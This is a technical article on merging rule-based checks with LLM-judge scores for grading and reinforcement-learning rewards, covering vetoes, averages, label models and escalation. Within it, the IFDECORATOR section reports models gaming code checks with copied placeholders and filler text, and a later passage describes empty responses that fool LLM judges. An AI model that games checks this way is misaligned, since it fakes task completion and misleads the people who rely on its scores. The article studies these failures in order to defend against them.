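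## Merging rule-based and model scores into one verdict

An exact check rejects an empty response that an LLM judge might accept, but it might also reject a correct rewording that the LLM judge recognizes. Using both requires a formula for combining their verdicts, and the choice of formula matters when they disagree. For example, a response might pass the check, which counts as 100, and get 0 out of 100 from the LLM judge. If the LLM judge has a veto, the response is rejected, while an equal average gives it 50.

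### A veto by an exact check

A veto accepts a response only if every judge accepts it. If each verdict $v_i$ is 1 or 0, the merged verdict is

$$V = v_1 \times v_2 \times \dots \times v_k.$$

When the LLM judge gives a score $s$ instead, the combined score is $c \times s$, where the check's verdict $c$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, so a failed check sets the score to zero. Anthropic's option of requiring every grader to pass is a veto, because any single failure fails the response.

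Letting either judge veto a response reduces wrong acceptances but increases wrong rejections. Suppose a rule-based check accepts 30% of bad responses and rejects 2% of good ones, while an LLM judge accepts 20% of bad responses and rejects 10% of good ones. If their errors are independent, requiring both to pass a response would accept 6% of bad responses and reject 11.8% of good ones. Requiring only one to pass it would accept 44% of bad responses and reject 0.2% of good ones. A veto therefore suits essential requirements that code can check with few errors.

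The LLM judge can also reject a response that passes the code checks. *IFDECORATOR* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) trains models to follow instructions with a reward of 1 or 0. A response earns the 1 only if it passes every code check, every criterion that a language model applies, and a separate "intent check", in which a language model works out what the user wanted and decides whether the response provides it. The paper illustrates the need for the intent check with a user who asks for a blog post title in double angle brackets, like `<<title>>`. The code looks for paired brackets, so a model can pass the code check by returning the placeholder `<<title>>` itself.

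To measure such tricks, Guo and colleagues wrote trap instructions and code that recognizes four kinds of trick, including copied placeholders and filler such as "p p p". The trained model used a trick on 14.53% of trap instructions without the intent check and 7.60% with it. Training on code checks alone pushed the share as high as 65.7%. The traps never affected the reward, so the model couldn't learn to avoid them, but the code would miss any trick outside those four kinds.

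The main weakness of a veto is that it treats all failures alike. A response that meets seven of eight requirements gets the same 0 as gibberish. If every response to a prompt gets 0, a training method that compares them learns nothing from that prompt. Guo and colleagues therefore removed prompts that were too hard. Keeping those prompts lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's IFEval score from 83.7% to 79.1%.

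### A weighted average after rescaling

An average lets a good score from one judge make up for a bad score from another:

$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i \hat{s}_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad \hat{s}_i = \frac{s_i - \min_i}{\max_i - \min_i},$$

where $\min_i$ and $\max_i$ are judge $i$'s lowest and highest scores in the data set and $w_i$ is its weight. The formula assumes that such trade-offs make sense and that a gap of 0.1 means about as much on one judge's scale as on another's.

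Rescaling doesn't guarantee the latter, because the two most extreme responses set the scale. Suppose an LLM judge's scores run from 6 to 10, and it gives response A a 9 and response B a 7. A program counts one keyword in A and three in B, and the two scores have equal weight.

| Keyword counts in the data set | A's average | B's average | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | A |
| 0 to 3 | 0.54 | 0.63 | B |

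If one response elsewhere in the data set repeats a keyword 20 times, the winner changes from B to A. A team can prevent this by fixing the score range in advance and clipping any score outside it. Standardized scores, which Chang and colleagues used to average BLEU with a reward model, are less sensitive to one extreme value but still affected by it.

Even with equal weights, the score that varies more has more influence on the verdict. A pass-or-fail check always scores 0 or 100, while an LLM judge may give nearly every response between 60 and 90. Failing the check therefore lowers the combined score by 50 points, while the judge's whole usual range shifts it by only 15. When one response passes and the other fails, the check nearly always decides which one scores higher, much as a veto would.

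### Averaging code with a judge, item by item

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) tests averaging in detail. Its method, reinforcement learning from checklist feedback (RLCF), scores each response to an instruction against a checklist written for that instruction.

Each checklist starts with four small models answering the instruction. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, reads their answers and lists the ways a response could fail. It phrases each as a yes-or-no question and gives it an importance weight from 0 to 100. Every checklist also includes a standard question about directness and tone, with a weight of 100. The researchers added it because early versions of the trained model sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself.

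The 72B model then acts as the LLM judge. It scores each response on each question 25 times, from 0 to 100, and the method averages the scores. The model may also write a Python check for a question, but its prompt forbids approximation and recommends declining to write one "95% of the time". In one of the prompt's examples, a question about whether a course plan includes two midterm exams and a final gets no code, because this can be worded in many ways. A question about whether a text contains any Arabic does get code, which looks up each character's number in the Unicode standard.

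A passed check counts as 100 and a failed one as 0. If $j_i$ is the judge's average score on question $i$ and $c_i$ the code's result, the response's score is

$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad s_i = \begin{cases} (c_i + j_i)/2 & \text{if question } i \text{ has code} \\ j_i & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The model being trained writes two responses per instruction, and the one with the higher score is treated as preferred. The researchers keep only the 40% of pairs whose scores differ most on at least one question, then train the model to make the preferred responses more likely.

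In one of the paper's examples, the task is to translate "Hello how are you doing?" into Spanish. The checklist gives a weight of 100 each to whether the text is in Spanish and whether it is an accurate and complete translation. One response was a correct translation, and the other was gibberish that mixed Spanish words with fragments of other languages. The code gave both responses 100, while the judge gave the correct translation 95.2 and the gibberish 0.

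The table shows the results of applying a score and a veto to these figures. It assumes that the code covers only the question about Spanish and that the judge's score applies to both questions. It omits the standard question. The last row is invented.

| Response | Code | Judge | RLCF average | Veto by code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct translation | 100 | 95.2 | 96.4 | 95.2 |
| Gibberish | 100 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
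| Correct translation that the code wrongly fails | 0 | 95.2 | 71.4 | 0 |

Averaging the scores gives the gibberish 25 points for wrongly passing the rule-based check, while a veto leaves it at the judge's 0 because passing adds nothing. A good answer that wrongly fails the check loses 25 points in the average and all its points under a veto. The average still ranks the good translation far above the gibberish, which is enough for the training step on this pair. But if the gibberish had been paired with a blank response, the 25 points would have made it the preferred answer.

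The example also shows how hard it is to limit code to exact checks. The prompt restricted the code to Python's standard library, which has no language detector, so the check probably looked for characters or words common in Spanish. The prompt forbade that kind of approximation.

### What the code contributed

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with code alone, with the judge alone, and with both together. They tested the resulting models on FollowBench, whose instructions contain one to five requirements. The table gives the percentage of instructions for which the model's response met every requirement.

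| Scores used in training | Format | Style | Situation | Content | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 60.0 | 87.3 | 78.1 | 60.0 | 71.4 |
| Code only | 62.7 | 90.7 | 81.8 | 59.2 | 73.6 |
| Judge only | 68.7 | 91.3 | 80.0 | 55.2 | 73.8 |
| Both | 64.0 | 90.7 | 80.0 | 66.4 | 75.3 |

Combining code with the LLM judge gave the best average, 1.5 points above the judge alone. That whole lead comes from content requirements, such as having to consider inflation in an answer about interest rates, which code can rarely check. On format, where code should help most, adding it lowered the result by 4.7 points. Given this pattern and the lack of a margin of error, the higher average is weak evidence that the code itself helped.

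For the base version of the model, which had no training as an assistant, leaving out the code was usually better. Without it, the FollowBench score rose from 51.7 to 55.3, and the score on Arena-Hard, a test on real user requests, rose from 19.4 to 23.1. AlpacaEval scores were about equal, at 11.0 without the code and 11.2 with it, but with length control they were 13.9 without it and 10.5 with it. A base model probably writes more text like the gibberish above, so wrong passes may do more harm, though the paper doesn't test this.

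The content of the checklist mattered at least as much as the code. When Qwen2.5-72B wrote checklists from the instruction alone, without sample answers, the FollowBench average was 72.8 instead of 75.3. The code didn't save computing time, since the LLM judge still had to score every question. Scoring took 92 hours on eight H100 GPUs with 25 scores per question, and 40 hours with five.

Agreement with preference labels poorly predicted which score would train the better model. On the hard chat questions in RewardBench, the checklist score picked the better response 80.7% of the time and the Skywork reward model 89.9%. But training on Skywork's scores lowered the FollowBench average from 71.4 to 69.5, while training on the checklist score (RLCF) raised it to 75.3. The Skywork-trained model scored higher on AlpacaEval, 44.8 against 36.2, so the checklist's advantage is mainly in following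 detailed instructions.

### Majority vote

A vote needs no common scale. Each judge contributes $v_i = +1$ for the first response, $-1$ for the second or 0 for an abstention, and the verdict is the sign of

$$v_1 + v_2 + \dots + v_k.$$

A majority vote works well if the judges are about equally accurate and err independently. An LLM judge and several rule-based judges usually differ too much in accuracy for this. Suppose the LLM judge is right on 80% of pairs and each of three rule-based judges on 65%, with independent errors. A majority vote of the four, with a coin flip for two-to-two ties, is right on 76.9% of pairs, which is worse than the LLM judge alone.

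Letting the LLM judge break ties raises the figure to 82.1%. The judge is then overruled only when all three programs vote against it. The weights of a label model show that this is the best possible rule for these accuracies.

### A label model and its log-odds weights

A label model weights each vote by the judge's estimated accuracy. The weight follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose each response is equally likely to be the better one, and judge $i$ is right with probability $p_i$ whichever response that is. If the judge votes for the first response, the odds that the first response is better are multiplied by

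$$\frac{P(\text{vote for first} \mid \text{first is better})}{P(\text{vote for first} \mid \text{second is better})} = \frac{p_i}{1 - p_i}.$$

A vote for the second response divides the odds by the same number. If the judges err independently, their factors multiply, so their logarithms add:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{first is better} \mid \text{votes})}{P(\text{second is better} \mid \text{votes})} = \sum_i v_i \log \frac{p_i}{1 - p_i}.$$

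Each judge's weight is therefore $\log(p_i/(1-p_i))$, using natural logarithms. A judge that is right half the time has a weight of zero. The LLM judge in the example gets $\log(0.80/0.20) = 1.39$ and each program gets $\log(0.65/0.35) = 0.62$. The next table assumes that the LLM judge voted for response A.

| Programs' votes | Sum of weights | Probability that A is better |
|---|---|---|
| All three for A | 1.39 + 1.86 = 3.24 | 96% |
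| Two for A, one for B | 1.39 + 0.62 = 2.01 | 88% |
| One for A, two for B | 1.39 − 0.62 = 0.77 | 68% |
| All three for B | 1.39 − 1.86 = −0.47 | 38% |

It takes three programs to override the LLM judge. The label model also gives each verdict a probability, so a team can tell a 96% verdict from a 62% one.

For pass-or-fail judging, the same reasoning leads to separate weights for a pass and a failure. Suppose a check passes 99% of good responses and 60% of bad ones. A pass multiplies the odds that the response is good by only 0.99/0.60 = 1.65, while a failure divides them by 0.40/0.01 = 40. If the check never failed a good response, a failure would reduce the odds to zero and so act as a veto.

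The accuracies can come from labeled pairs, but a label model can also estimate them without labels, from how often the judges agree. Two independent judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

$$a_{ij} = p_i p_j + (1 - p_i)(1 - p_j),$$

which rearranges to $2a_{ij} - 1 = (2p_i - 1)(2p_j - 1)$. Three judges give three such equations with three unknowns, and the solution for the first judge is

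$$(2p_1 - 1)^2 = \frac{(2a_{12} - 1)(2a_{13} - 1)}{2a_{23} - 1}.$$

In the example, the LLM judge agrees with each program on 59% of pairs, and any two programs agree on 54.5%. The right-hand side is 0.18 × 0.18 / 0.09 = 0.36, so $2p_1 - 1$ is 0.6 and $p_1$ is 80%, which is the correct value. Taking the positive square root assumes the judge is better than chance.

### When two programs are near-copies

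Now suppose that two of the three programs are nearly the same. Each is still right on 65% of pairs, but the two agree with each other on 96%. If the LLM judge votes for A and all three programs vote for B, the weights still give A a 38% chance of being the better response. The true figure is 53%, because the second copy's vote adds almost no information. The label model counts that vote in full, so it picks B even though A is more likely to be better.

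The damage is greater when the model estimates accuracy from agreement. Each copy agrees with the LLM judge on 59% of pairs and with the other copy on 96%, so the formula for a copy gives

$$(2p - 1)^2 = \frac{0.18 \times 0.92}{0.18} = 0.92,$$

or an accuracy of 98%. Fitting all six agreement rates together by least squares also gives about 98% for each copy, and 60% for the LLM judge and 56% for the third program. The label model treats the near-copies' agreement as evidence that both are right, and since the LLM judge often disagrees with them, its estimated accuracy falls.

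The next table gives the accuracy of several ways of merging the four judges, calculated from these figures.

| Method | Three independent programs | Two programs are near-copies |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge alone | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Majority vote, coin flip for ties | 76.9% | 72.3% |
| Log-odds weights, each accuracy measured on labels | 82.1% | 79.0% |
| Log-odds weights, accuracies estimated from agreement | 82.1% | 66.2% |
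| All weights fitted together on labels | 82.1% | 80.0% |

The label model fitted without labels does worst, 14 points below the LLM judge, because it outputs the verdict of the two copies of one program whenever they agree. Fitting all the weights together splits that program's influence between the copies, giving each a weight of about 0.32 instead of 0.62. The three programs' weights then add up to less than the LLM judge's, so the best merged verdict is always the same as the LLM judge's.

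Programs that one model writes from similar rubrics can easily come close to this case. PAJAMA's text comparison removes functions with similar code, but two functions with different code can still count nearly the same thing. A better test is to compare their votes on labeled pairs, especially how often they are wrong on the same pairs. Dependence doesn't always cause this much harm, since the label model of Huang and colleagues beat a majority vote in 2025. Choosing committee members by their agreement with labels helps exclude the worst ones but doesn't prevent shared errors.

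### Weaver: 33 models and almost no labels

Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, use a label model to choose the best of 100 answers that Llama 3.3 70B wrote for each question in mathematics, science and general knowledge. The label model combined scores from 33 reward models and LLM judges, but no rule-based programs.

Weaver first turns every score into a yes or no, because reward models and LLM judges use different scales. It then drops the scorers that look unreliable. It estimates how accurate each remaining scorer is, separately for correct and incorrect answers, from how often the scorers agree with one another. It then picks the answer with the highest probability of being correct. Weaver needs labels for only about 1% of the questions, which it uses to estimate how often Llama's answers are correct.

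| Method | Correct answers chosen, average of four test sets |
|---|---|
| Take the first answer | 68.4% |
| Plain average of ten top-ranked reward models | 69.1% |
| Take the most common answer | 72.2% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Always pick a correct answer if there is one | 91.9% |

Weaver led the plain average by nearly 19 points partly because the two methods combined different members. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues gave both methods the same members, Weaver led by 2.4 to 10.1 points, depending on the test set. Weights learned directly from labels need many more labels. With every answer labeled, learned weights beat the plain average by up to 11.2 points, but with only 1% of the labels, their accuracy fell by 20.1% on average.

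Adding members helped less and less, which Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute to shared biases on hard questions. They also point out that a developer can rewrite a weak program until it is accurate enough for a label model, but usually can't do the same with somebody else's trained model.

### Modeling the shared causes of error

Judges that are near-copies of each other are the simplest case of dependence. More often, judges err together because they respond to the same feature, such as length. *CARE* handles this by assuming that every score depends on the response's quality and on a few hidden "confounders" that affect several judges.

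The method begins with the inverse of the judges' covariance matrix, $\Theta$. Its entries show which pairs of judges remain related once all the other judges' scores are taken into account. CARE splits it into two parts,

$$\Theta = S - L,$$

where $S$ has few nonzero entries and represents direct links between particular judges, such as near-copies. The matrix $L$ represents a small number of hidden causes that many judges share. The version for numerical scores, CARE-SVD, treats the strongest hidden cause as quality and weights each judge by how closely its scores follow that cause.

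This step is also the riskiest. If most judges respond more strongly to length than to quality, the strongest shared cause is length, and CARE will reward long answers. The paper recommends using a small set of human ratings when this is a danger. A second version, CARE-Tensor, handles yes-or-no verdicts and preferences. It sorts the judges into three groups with few links between them and compares patterns across the groups, which can separate quality from a stronger confounder. In a simulation with a dominant confounder, CARE-SVD's accuracy fell toward chance while CARE-Tensor stayed accurate, although the researchers gave CARE-Tensor the correct grouping.

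The next table shows the share of correct verdicts on six public data sets, with small LLM judges of up to 14 billion parameters.

| Data set | Majority vote | Average | Label model | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 51.7% | 55.1% | 54.3% | 58.0% | 56.4% |
| CivilComments (toxicity) | 69.1% | 69.0% | 73.9% | 77.8% | 74.9% |
| PKU, better response | 70.1% | 72.6% | 57.5% | 69.1% | 77.9% |
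| PKU, safer response | 69.8% | 71.7% | 57.0% | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| SHP (Reddit answers) | 62.6% | 63.4% | 61.9% | 54.3% | 69.5% |
| Summaries | 60.0% | 68.3% | 70.5% | 69.5% | 81.4% |

On the two PKU sets, the ordinary label model scored more than 12 points below a simple majority vote. Its independence assumption probably failed there, much as it does with near-copies. CARE-Tensor beat the plain average on all six sets, while CARE-SVD did worse than the average on three. A team that can't test both versions would be safer with CARE-Tensor. Both versions still use some labels, since the researchers tuned the settings on 15% of the data.

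### Programs in a committee of LLM judges

*CARE* tested ten LLM judges together with 30 programs written by GPT-4o on FeedbackQA, a data set where the task was to predict people's ratings of answers from 1 to 5. The researchers added the programs one at a time, always choosing the one that most reduced the error on labeled validation data, and stopped when four additions in a row brought no improvement.

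With eight programs added to the committee, CARE's average error was 15.2% lower than a majority vote's and 11.1% lower than that of a label model for numerical scores. These percentages compare ways of merging scores, so they don't show how much the programs contributed. The programs presumably helped a little, since the search kept only those that reduced the validation error.

The sample programs are crude. One returns the Flesch readability score divided by ten. Another, meant to measure logical coherence, returns the share of names in the question that also appear in the answer, and gives every answer full marks when the question contains no names.

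Another experiment shows a better use for a crude program. The researchers added a judge that responded only to length, one that responded to particular words, and the ratings of two people. CARE reports how strongly each judge's scores follow each hidden cause, and four of the fourteen judges illustrate the result.

| Judge | Quality | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| First human rater | 0.34 | 0.08 |
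| Gemma-3-1B | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| Length program | 0.10 | 0.74 |

The length program shows which hidden cause is length, which in turn shows that Gemma-3-1B behaves more like a word counter than like the human raters. A team could add such a program to any committee for this purpose, even without giving its vote any weight.

No merging formula can fully correct an error that most of the judges share. *CARE* also tested the kind of empty response that Zhao and colleagues found could fool LLM judges. For the opener "Thought process:", CARE-Tensor cut wrong acceptances from 67.4% under a majority vote to zero. For the single word "Solution", it cut them only from 55.8% to 37.1%. A program that looks for a final answer would reject both, so giving it a veto works better here than a more elaborate way of counting votes.

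### A learned aggregator

With enough labels, a team can fit the merging formula itself. A learned aggregator is a function $f_\theta$ that maps several judges' scores to one. Its parameters $\theta$ minimize the error on labeled examples:

$$\min_\theta \sum_n \left( f_\theta(s_{n1}, \dots, s_{nK}) - y_n \right)^2,$$

where $s_{nk}$ is judge $k$'s score for example $n$ and $y_n$ is the label. Page's essay grader was an early learned aggregator whose inputs were all counts. Fitting the weights together deals with near-copies, and a flexible function can also learn that a feature helps up to a point and then hurts. The main assumption is that future responses will resemble the labeled ones.

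Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, tested this with ten LLM judges, each with its own rubric, such as truthfulness or conciseness. A language model supplied the target ratings by playing one of 14 characters, such as a child, a professor or a chief executive, chosen at random for each of 2,000 examples. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in these simulated ratings that each method accounted for.

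| Method | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 0.353 |
| Mean of ten judges | 0.498 |
| Linear regression | 0.544 |
| Generalized additive model | 0.575 |
| Small neural network | 0.578 |

A generalized additive model fits a separate curve for each judge and adds up the results. It did almost as well as the neural network, and a person can inspect its curves.

The improvement from 0.498 to 0.578 overstates what a team would gain when choosing between two responses. According to Sprejer and colleagues, the linear baselines took either the mean or the best single judge as input. If the linear baseline score of 0.544 came from the mean, more than half of the improvement came from stretching and shifting the mean's scale, which brings scores closer to the ratings without changing which of two responses scores higher.

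The simulated raters also limited the scores. When Sprejer and colleagues used the average of all 14 characters as the label, the additive model's $R^2$ rose to 0.695. With a single character's ratings as the label, it ranged from 0.442 for the child to 0.693 for a student. Real people may disagree in other ways, so these figures don't measure how well the aggregator would match human ratings.

All ten judges are language models, so the study doesn't show whether adding programs would help. Someone could test this with little extra work by running a few exact checks and counts on the same 2,000 answers and refitting the curves. Oprea and Bâra's result suggests a modest gain, since adding length to a reward model's inputs improved its accuracy by three points.

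A learned aggregator handles rare failures poorly. Sprejer and colleagues found that the harmlessness judge was among the least important in the additive model, but they measured importance by statistical significance, which depends on how often a judge's score varies as well as on how much it matters. A check that fails one response in a hundred would fail only about 16 of the 1,600 training examples, too few to fit its weight reliably. If the failure is serious, such as a leaked password or output that crashes the next program, the team can leave the check out of the fitting and apply it afterward as a veto.

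## Sending only doubtful cases to the LLM judge

In escalation, the rule-based judges score every pair and send only the doubtful ones to the LLM judge, whose verdict replaces theirs. This saves money, whereas merging verdicts does not if the LLM judge still has to read every response.

Huang and colleagues measure doubt in PAJAMA in two ways. One is the variance of the votes, which is highest when the programs split evenly. The other is the merged probability from the label model, which is near 0.5 for a doubtful pair. The two can differ, for example when five weak programs outvote four strong ones, since the vote is close but the probability may be far from 0.5. Pairs on which every program abstains also go to the LLM judge.

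An exact check passes or fails an answer without giving a probability, but a team can still send only the passes or only the fails to an LLM judge. Rule-based math checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, so an LLM judge could reread only the answers they fail.

### Cost and accuracy per pair

Let $c_P$ be the cost of running the programs on one pair, $c_L$ the cost of one LLM verdict, and $e$ the escalated share. The average cost per pair is

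$$C = c_P + e\,c_L.$$

This is cheaper than using the LLM judge alone whenever $c_P < (1 - e)\,c_L$, which nearly always holds for short functions. The same formula works for time.

For accuracy, split the pairs into kept and escalated ones. Let $P_k$ be the programs' accuracy on the kept pairs, and $L_k$ and $L_e$ the LLM judge's accuracy on the kept and escalated pairs. Then

$$A_{\text{hybrid}} = (1-e)P_k + e L_e, \qquad A_{\text{LLM}} = (1-e)L_k + e L_e,$$

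and subtracting one from the other gives

$$A_{\text{hybrid}} - A_{\text{LLM}} = (1-e)(P_k - L_k).$$

The LLM judge decides the escalated pairs whether or not the programs are used, so those pairs don't affect the comparison. Escalation is therefore more accurate than using the LLM judge alone only if the programs are more accurate than the LLM judge on the pairs they decide themselves.

Here is an invented example with 1,000 pairs, of which the programs escalate 300. The table counts correct verdicts.

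| | 700 kept pairs | 300 escalated pairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs alone | 595 | 165 | 760 |
| LLM judge alone | 616 | 210 | 826 |
| Escalation | 595 | 210 | 805 |

The programs are right on 85% of the pairs they keep, and the LLM judge would have been right on 88% of them. Because the programs keep 70% of all pairs, overall accuracy is 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 points lower than if the LLM judge scored every pair. If the LLM judge costs $5 per 1,000 pairs and the programs cost one cent, the total cost per 1,000 pairs falls from $5.00 to $1.51.

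### PAJAMA's sweep over 20 LLM judges

Huang and colleagues paired the programs with 20 open models and varied the share of pairs escalated to the model from 3.4% to 100%. At 3.4%, only the pairs on which every program abstained were escalated. With OLMo-2-7B, accuracy peaked at 80.0% when 32.4% of pairs were escalated, compared with 75.0% for the model alone. With Gemma-3-12B, accuracy was 83.9% when 32.4% of pairs were escalated and kept rising to 87.4% at full escalation.

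This is because, on the kept pairs, the programs were about 7.5 points more accurate than OLMo-2-7B but 5.3 points less accurate than Gemma-3-12B. These figures are the differences above divided by the kept share of 67.6%.

The same arithmetic applies to each step of the sweep. If accuracy rises by 1.6 points when another 9.7% of pairs go to the LLM judge, that judge must be 16.5 points more accurate than the programs on those pairs. The next table, calculated from the published figures, gives each model's lead over the programs in percentage points.

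| Pairs, from most to least doubtful | OLMo-2-7B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4% to 13.1% | +16.5 | +27.2 |
| 13.1% to 22.7% | +5.8 | +17.5 |
| 22.7% to 32.4% | +1.4 | +14.4 |
| 32.4% to 42.1% | −3.3 | +8.2 |
| 42.1% to 51.7% | −8.5 | +5.8 |
| 51.7% to 100% | −8.1 | +4.6 |

A team that cares only about accuracy should keep escalating pairs until the LLM judge is no more accurate than the programs on the pairs being escalated. OLMo-2-7B reaches that point after about a third of the pairs. Gemma-3-12B never reaches it, since it does better even on the pairs that are easiest for the programs.

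Huang and colleagues write that for most pairings with smaller models, accuracy peaks when 32% to 42% of cases are escalated. Sorting all 20 models by their own accuracy gives a clearer rule.

| LLM judge's accuracy alone | Models | Most accurate share to escalate |
|---|---|---|
| 48% to 71% | 7 | 3% to 13% |
| 75% to 82% | 5 | 32% to 42% |
| 84% to 88% | 8 | 100% |

Only the five models in the middle row gain much accuracy from escalation, because they are about as good as the programs. Of the seven weakest models, just one produced a combination that beat the programs alone. These peak accuracies come from trying every threshold on the test pairs, so a team would need its own labels to find the best threshold.

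Sending only the doubtful pairs to a strong model is faster than sending it every pair, but less accurate, and a smaller model that judges every pair can be a better choice. Sending 51.7% of pairs to Gemma-3-12B gave 85.2% accuracy at 17.5 pairs per second. Gemma-4-E4B, judging every pair without any programs, reached 85.4% at 23.4 pairs per second.

The approach is more useful at higher speeds. Escalating 32.4% of pairs to Gemma-4-E4B gave 83.0% at 62 pairs per second, while no LLM judge tested above 43 pairs per second scored higher than 71.4%. The reported speeds fit the formula for average time per pair almost exactly. With OLMo-2-7B, the programs take 2.3 milliseconds per pair and the model takes 58.7, so the average is 2.3 + 0.324 × 58.7 = 21.3 milliseconds. That is 47 pairs per second, which matches the reported figure. Huang and colleagues probably calculated the speeds this way rather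 than measuring them, and a live system would lose some time passing pairs to the LLM.

### Other ways to choose the pairs

Random escalation is the natural baseline, and its expected accuracy is a weighted average of the two judges' accuracies. Sending a random 32.4% of pairs to OLMo-2-7B would give about 77% accuracy, so choosing pairs by the programs' uncertainty adds about three points. Huang and colleagues also tried escalating the pairs with the longest prompts or the longest responses. For every model family they tested, both signals from the programs did better than these length rules and random choice.

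They also trained a router, a small ModernBERT model that predicts from the pair whether the programs will misjudge it. It barely beat random choice when trained on 2,170 labeled pairs. With 78,930, it came close to the programs' own signals but slowed the pipeline down. A team with that many labels would probably benefit more from using them to train a judge.

An ideal router would send the LLM judge exactly the pairs that the programs get wrong, about 22% of all pairs. It would do at least as well as the LLM judge alone, because every verdict it kept from the programs would be correct. With Gemma-3-12B as the judge, its accuracy would be at least 87.4%. PAJAMA's signals reached 82.5% while sending nearly the same share of pairs to the judge. The gap of at least 4.9 points comes from errors that the programs made without showing much doubt.

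### Confident errors

When two answers differ only in which planet they say is hotter, the judging function from the earlier examples abstains, and the pair goes to the LLM judge. But in the bread example, the function clearly prefers the answer that only restates the question. If the other programs also reward repeated words, the committee decides that pair without the LLM judge and gets it wrong. A model trained on the pipeline's verdicts could learn to restate questions instead of answering them, and those answers would never reach the LLM judge.

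PAJAMA must leave many errors uncorrected because they fall outside the doubtful pairs it sends to the LLM judge. Suppose its programs are right on only half of the 32.4% of pairs rated most doubtful. To reach 78% accuracy overall, they must be right on about 92% of the remaining pairs, which leaves roughly 6% of all pairs wrong and never sent to the LLM judge. If the programs are right on more than half of the doubtful pairs, this share is higher.

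Passing a confident error to a second judge helps only if that judge gets it right. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested this with Jev, a commercial "decision model" that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. They took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven data sets and checked three LLM judges' verdicts on them. In 96.0% of cases the LLM judge gave the same wrong answer, against 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. Even with thresholds chosen on the test data, passing Jev's doubtful cases to these judges beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points.

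Programs may complement an LLM judge better than another model does, because they work differently from LLMs. Gemma-3-12B scored 4.6 points higher than PAJAMA's programs on the pairs the programs judged with the most confidence, so it corrects at least some of their confident errors.

A random audit of the kept pairs shows how common such errors are. If 8% of the kept verdicts are wrong, people who check 500 of them will find about 40 errors and can estimate the error rate to within about 2.4 percentage points. They will correct only those 40, but they may notice a pattern that somebody can fix in the code. A rare fault that affects one kept pair in 500 still has a 37% chance of not appearing in the sample. The auditors should be people, since an LLM judge may repeat the error it is supposed to find.

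The audit sample has to be random. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) audited a pipeline that sent ambiguous responses to an LLM judge, once with a balanced sample and once with a sample chosen to contain many hard cases. The two audits gave different precision for the same experimental conditions. A team can check more of the hard cases if it records each case's probability of being chosen and weights the case by the inverse of that probability. If auditors check 1% of kept pairs and 10% of escalated ones, each error counts as 100 among the kept pairs and 10 among the escalated ones.

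### Thresholds with a guarantee

An audit measures the error rate after the threshold is in place. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, choose the threshold so that the error rate has a guaranteed limit. The user picks a tolerated rate of disagreement with people, $\alpha$, and a tolerated chance $\delta$ that the procedure fails. The method then finds a confidence threshold $\lambda$ for which

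$$P(\text{judge agrees with people} \mid \text{confidence} \ge \lambda) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

holds with probability at least $1 - \delta$.

The procedure needs a few hundred cases labeled by people. It starts with a very strict threshold, counts the accepted cases and the errors among them, and computes the highest true error rate compatible with those counts. If this upper bound is at most $\alpha$, it loosens the threshold and repeats the test. It stops at the first failure and uses the last threshold that passed.

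With no errors among $m$ accepted cases, the bound on the error rate is $1 - \delta^{1/m}$, so for $\delta = 0.05$, certifying a rate below 5% takes 59 accepted cases without an error. If a threshold gives 10 errors among 200 accepted cases, the measured rate is 5% but the bound is about 8.3%, so the threshold would pass for $\alpha = 0.10$ and fail for $\alpha = 0.08$.

For a chain of judges, Jung and colleagues divide $\delta$ equally among them and calibrate each judge on the cases that the earlier ones passed along. The last judge may decline to answer, and the guarantee covers only the cases that some judge answers. On Chatbot Arena, with a target of 85% agreement and $\delta = 0.10$, a chain of Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 met the target in 91.0% of 1,000 random splits of the data and left 36.8% of the pairs unjudged. GPT-4 alone met the target in only 54.4% of splits when its threshold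 was the loosest one that met the target on the labeled cases, with no safety margin.

The cost depended on how the judges measured confidence. The version above ran each judge five times with different examples in the prompt, and cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every pair. With one run per judge, it cost 0.66 times as much as the same GPT-4 baseline and judged 60.9% of the pairs. Programs could supply the confidence score for almost nothing. The guarantee doesn't require the score to be an accurate probability, but a poor score leaves more cases for the next judge or for people.

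Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, offer a looser guarantee with a simpler rule. It accepts a threshold if

$$\text{errors} \le \alpha \times \text{accepted cases} - 1.$$

With 200 accepted cases and $\alpha = 0.10$, SCOPE's rule allows 19 errors, while the exact bound with $\delta = 0.05$ allows only 12. However, SCOPE limits the error rate only on average over many calibration sets, so the threshold from any one set may give an error rate above $\alpha$. In tests at $\alpha = 0.10$, error rates stayed between 9.7% and 9.9%. On MT-Bench, Llama-3.1-70B could judge 54% of pairs at that level and Qwen2.5-7B only 25%.

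How much must PAJAMA escalate to reach a 10% error rate on the pairs it keeps? A formula in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) gives a minimum for any confidence score. If a judge's overall error rate is $\mu$, it must pass on at least

$$\frac{\mu - \alpha}{1 - \alpha}$$

of the cases. For PAJAMA's 21.9% errors this is 13.2%, and PAJAMA could stop there only if the programs were wrong on every pair it passed on.

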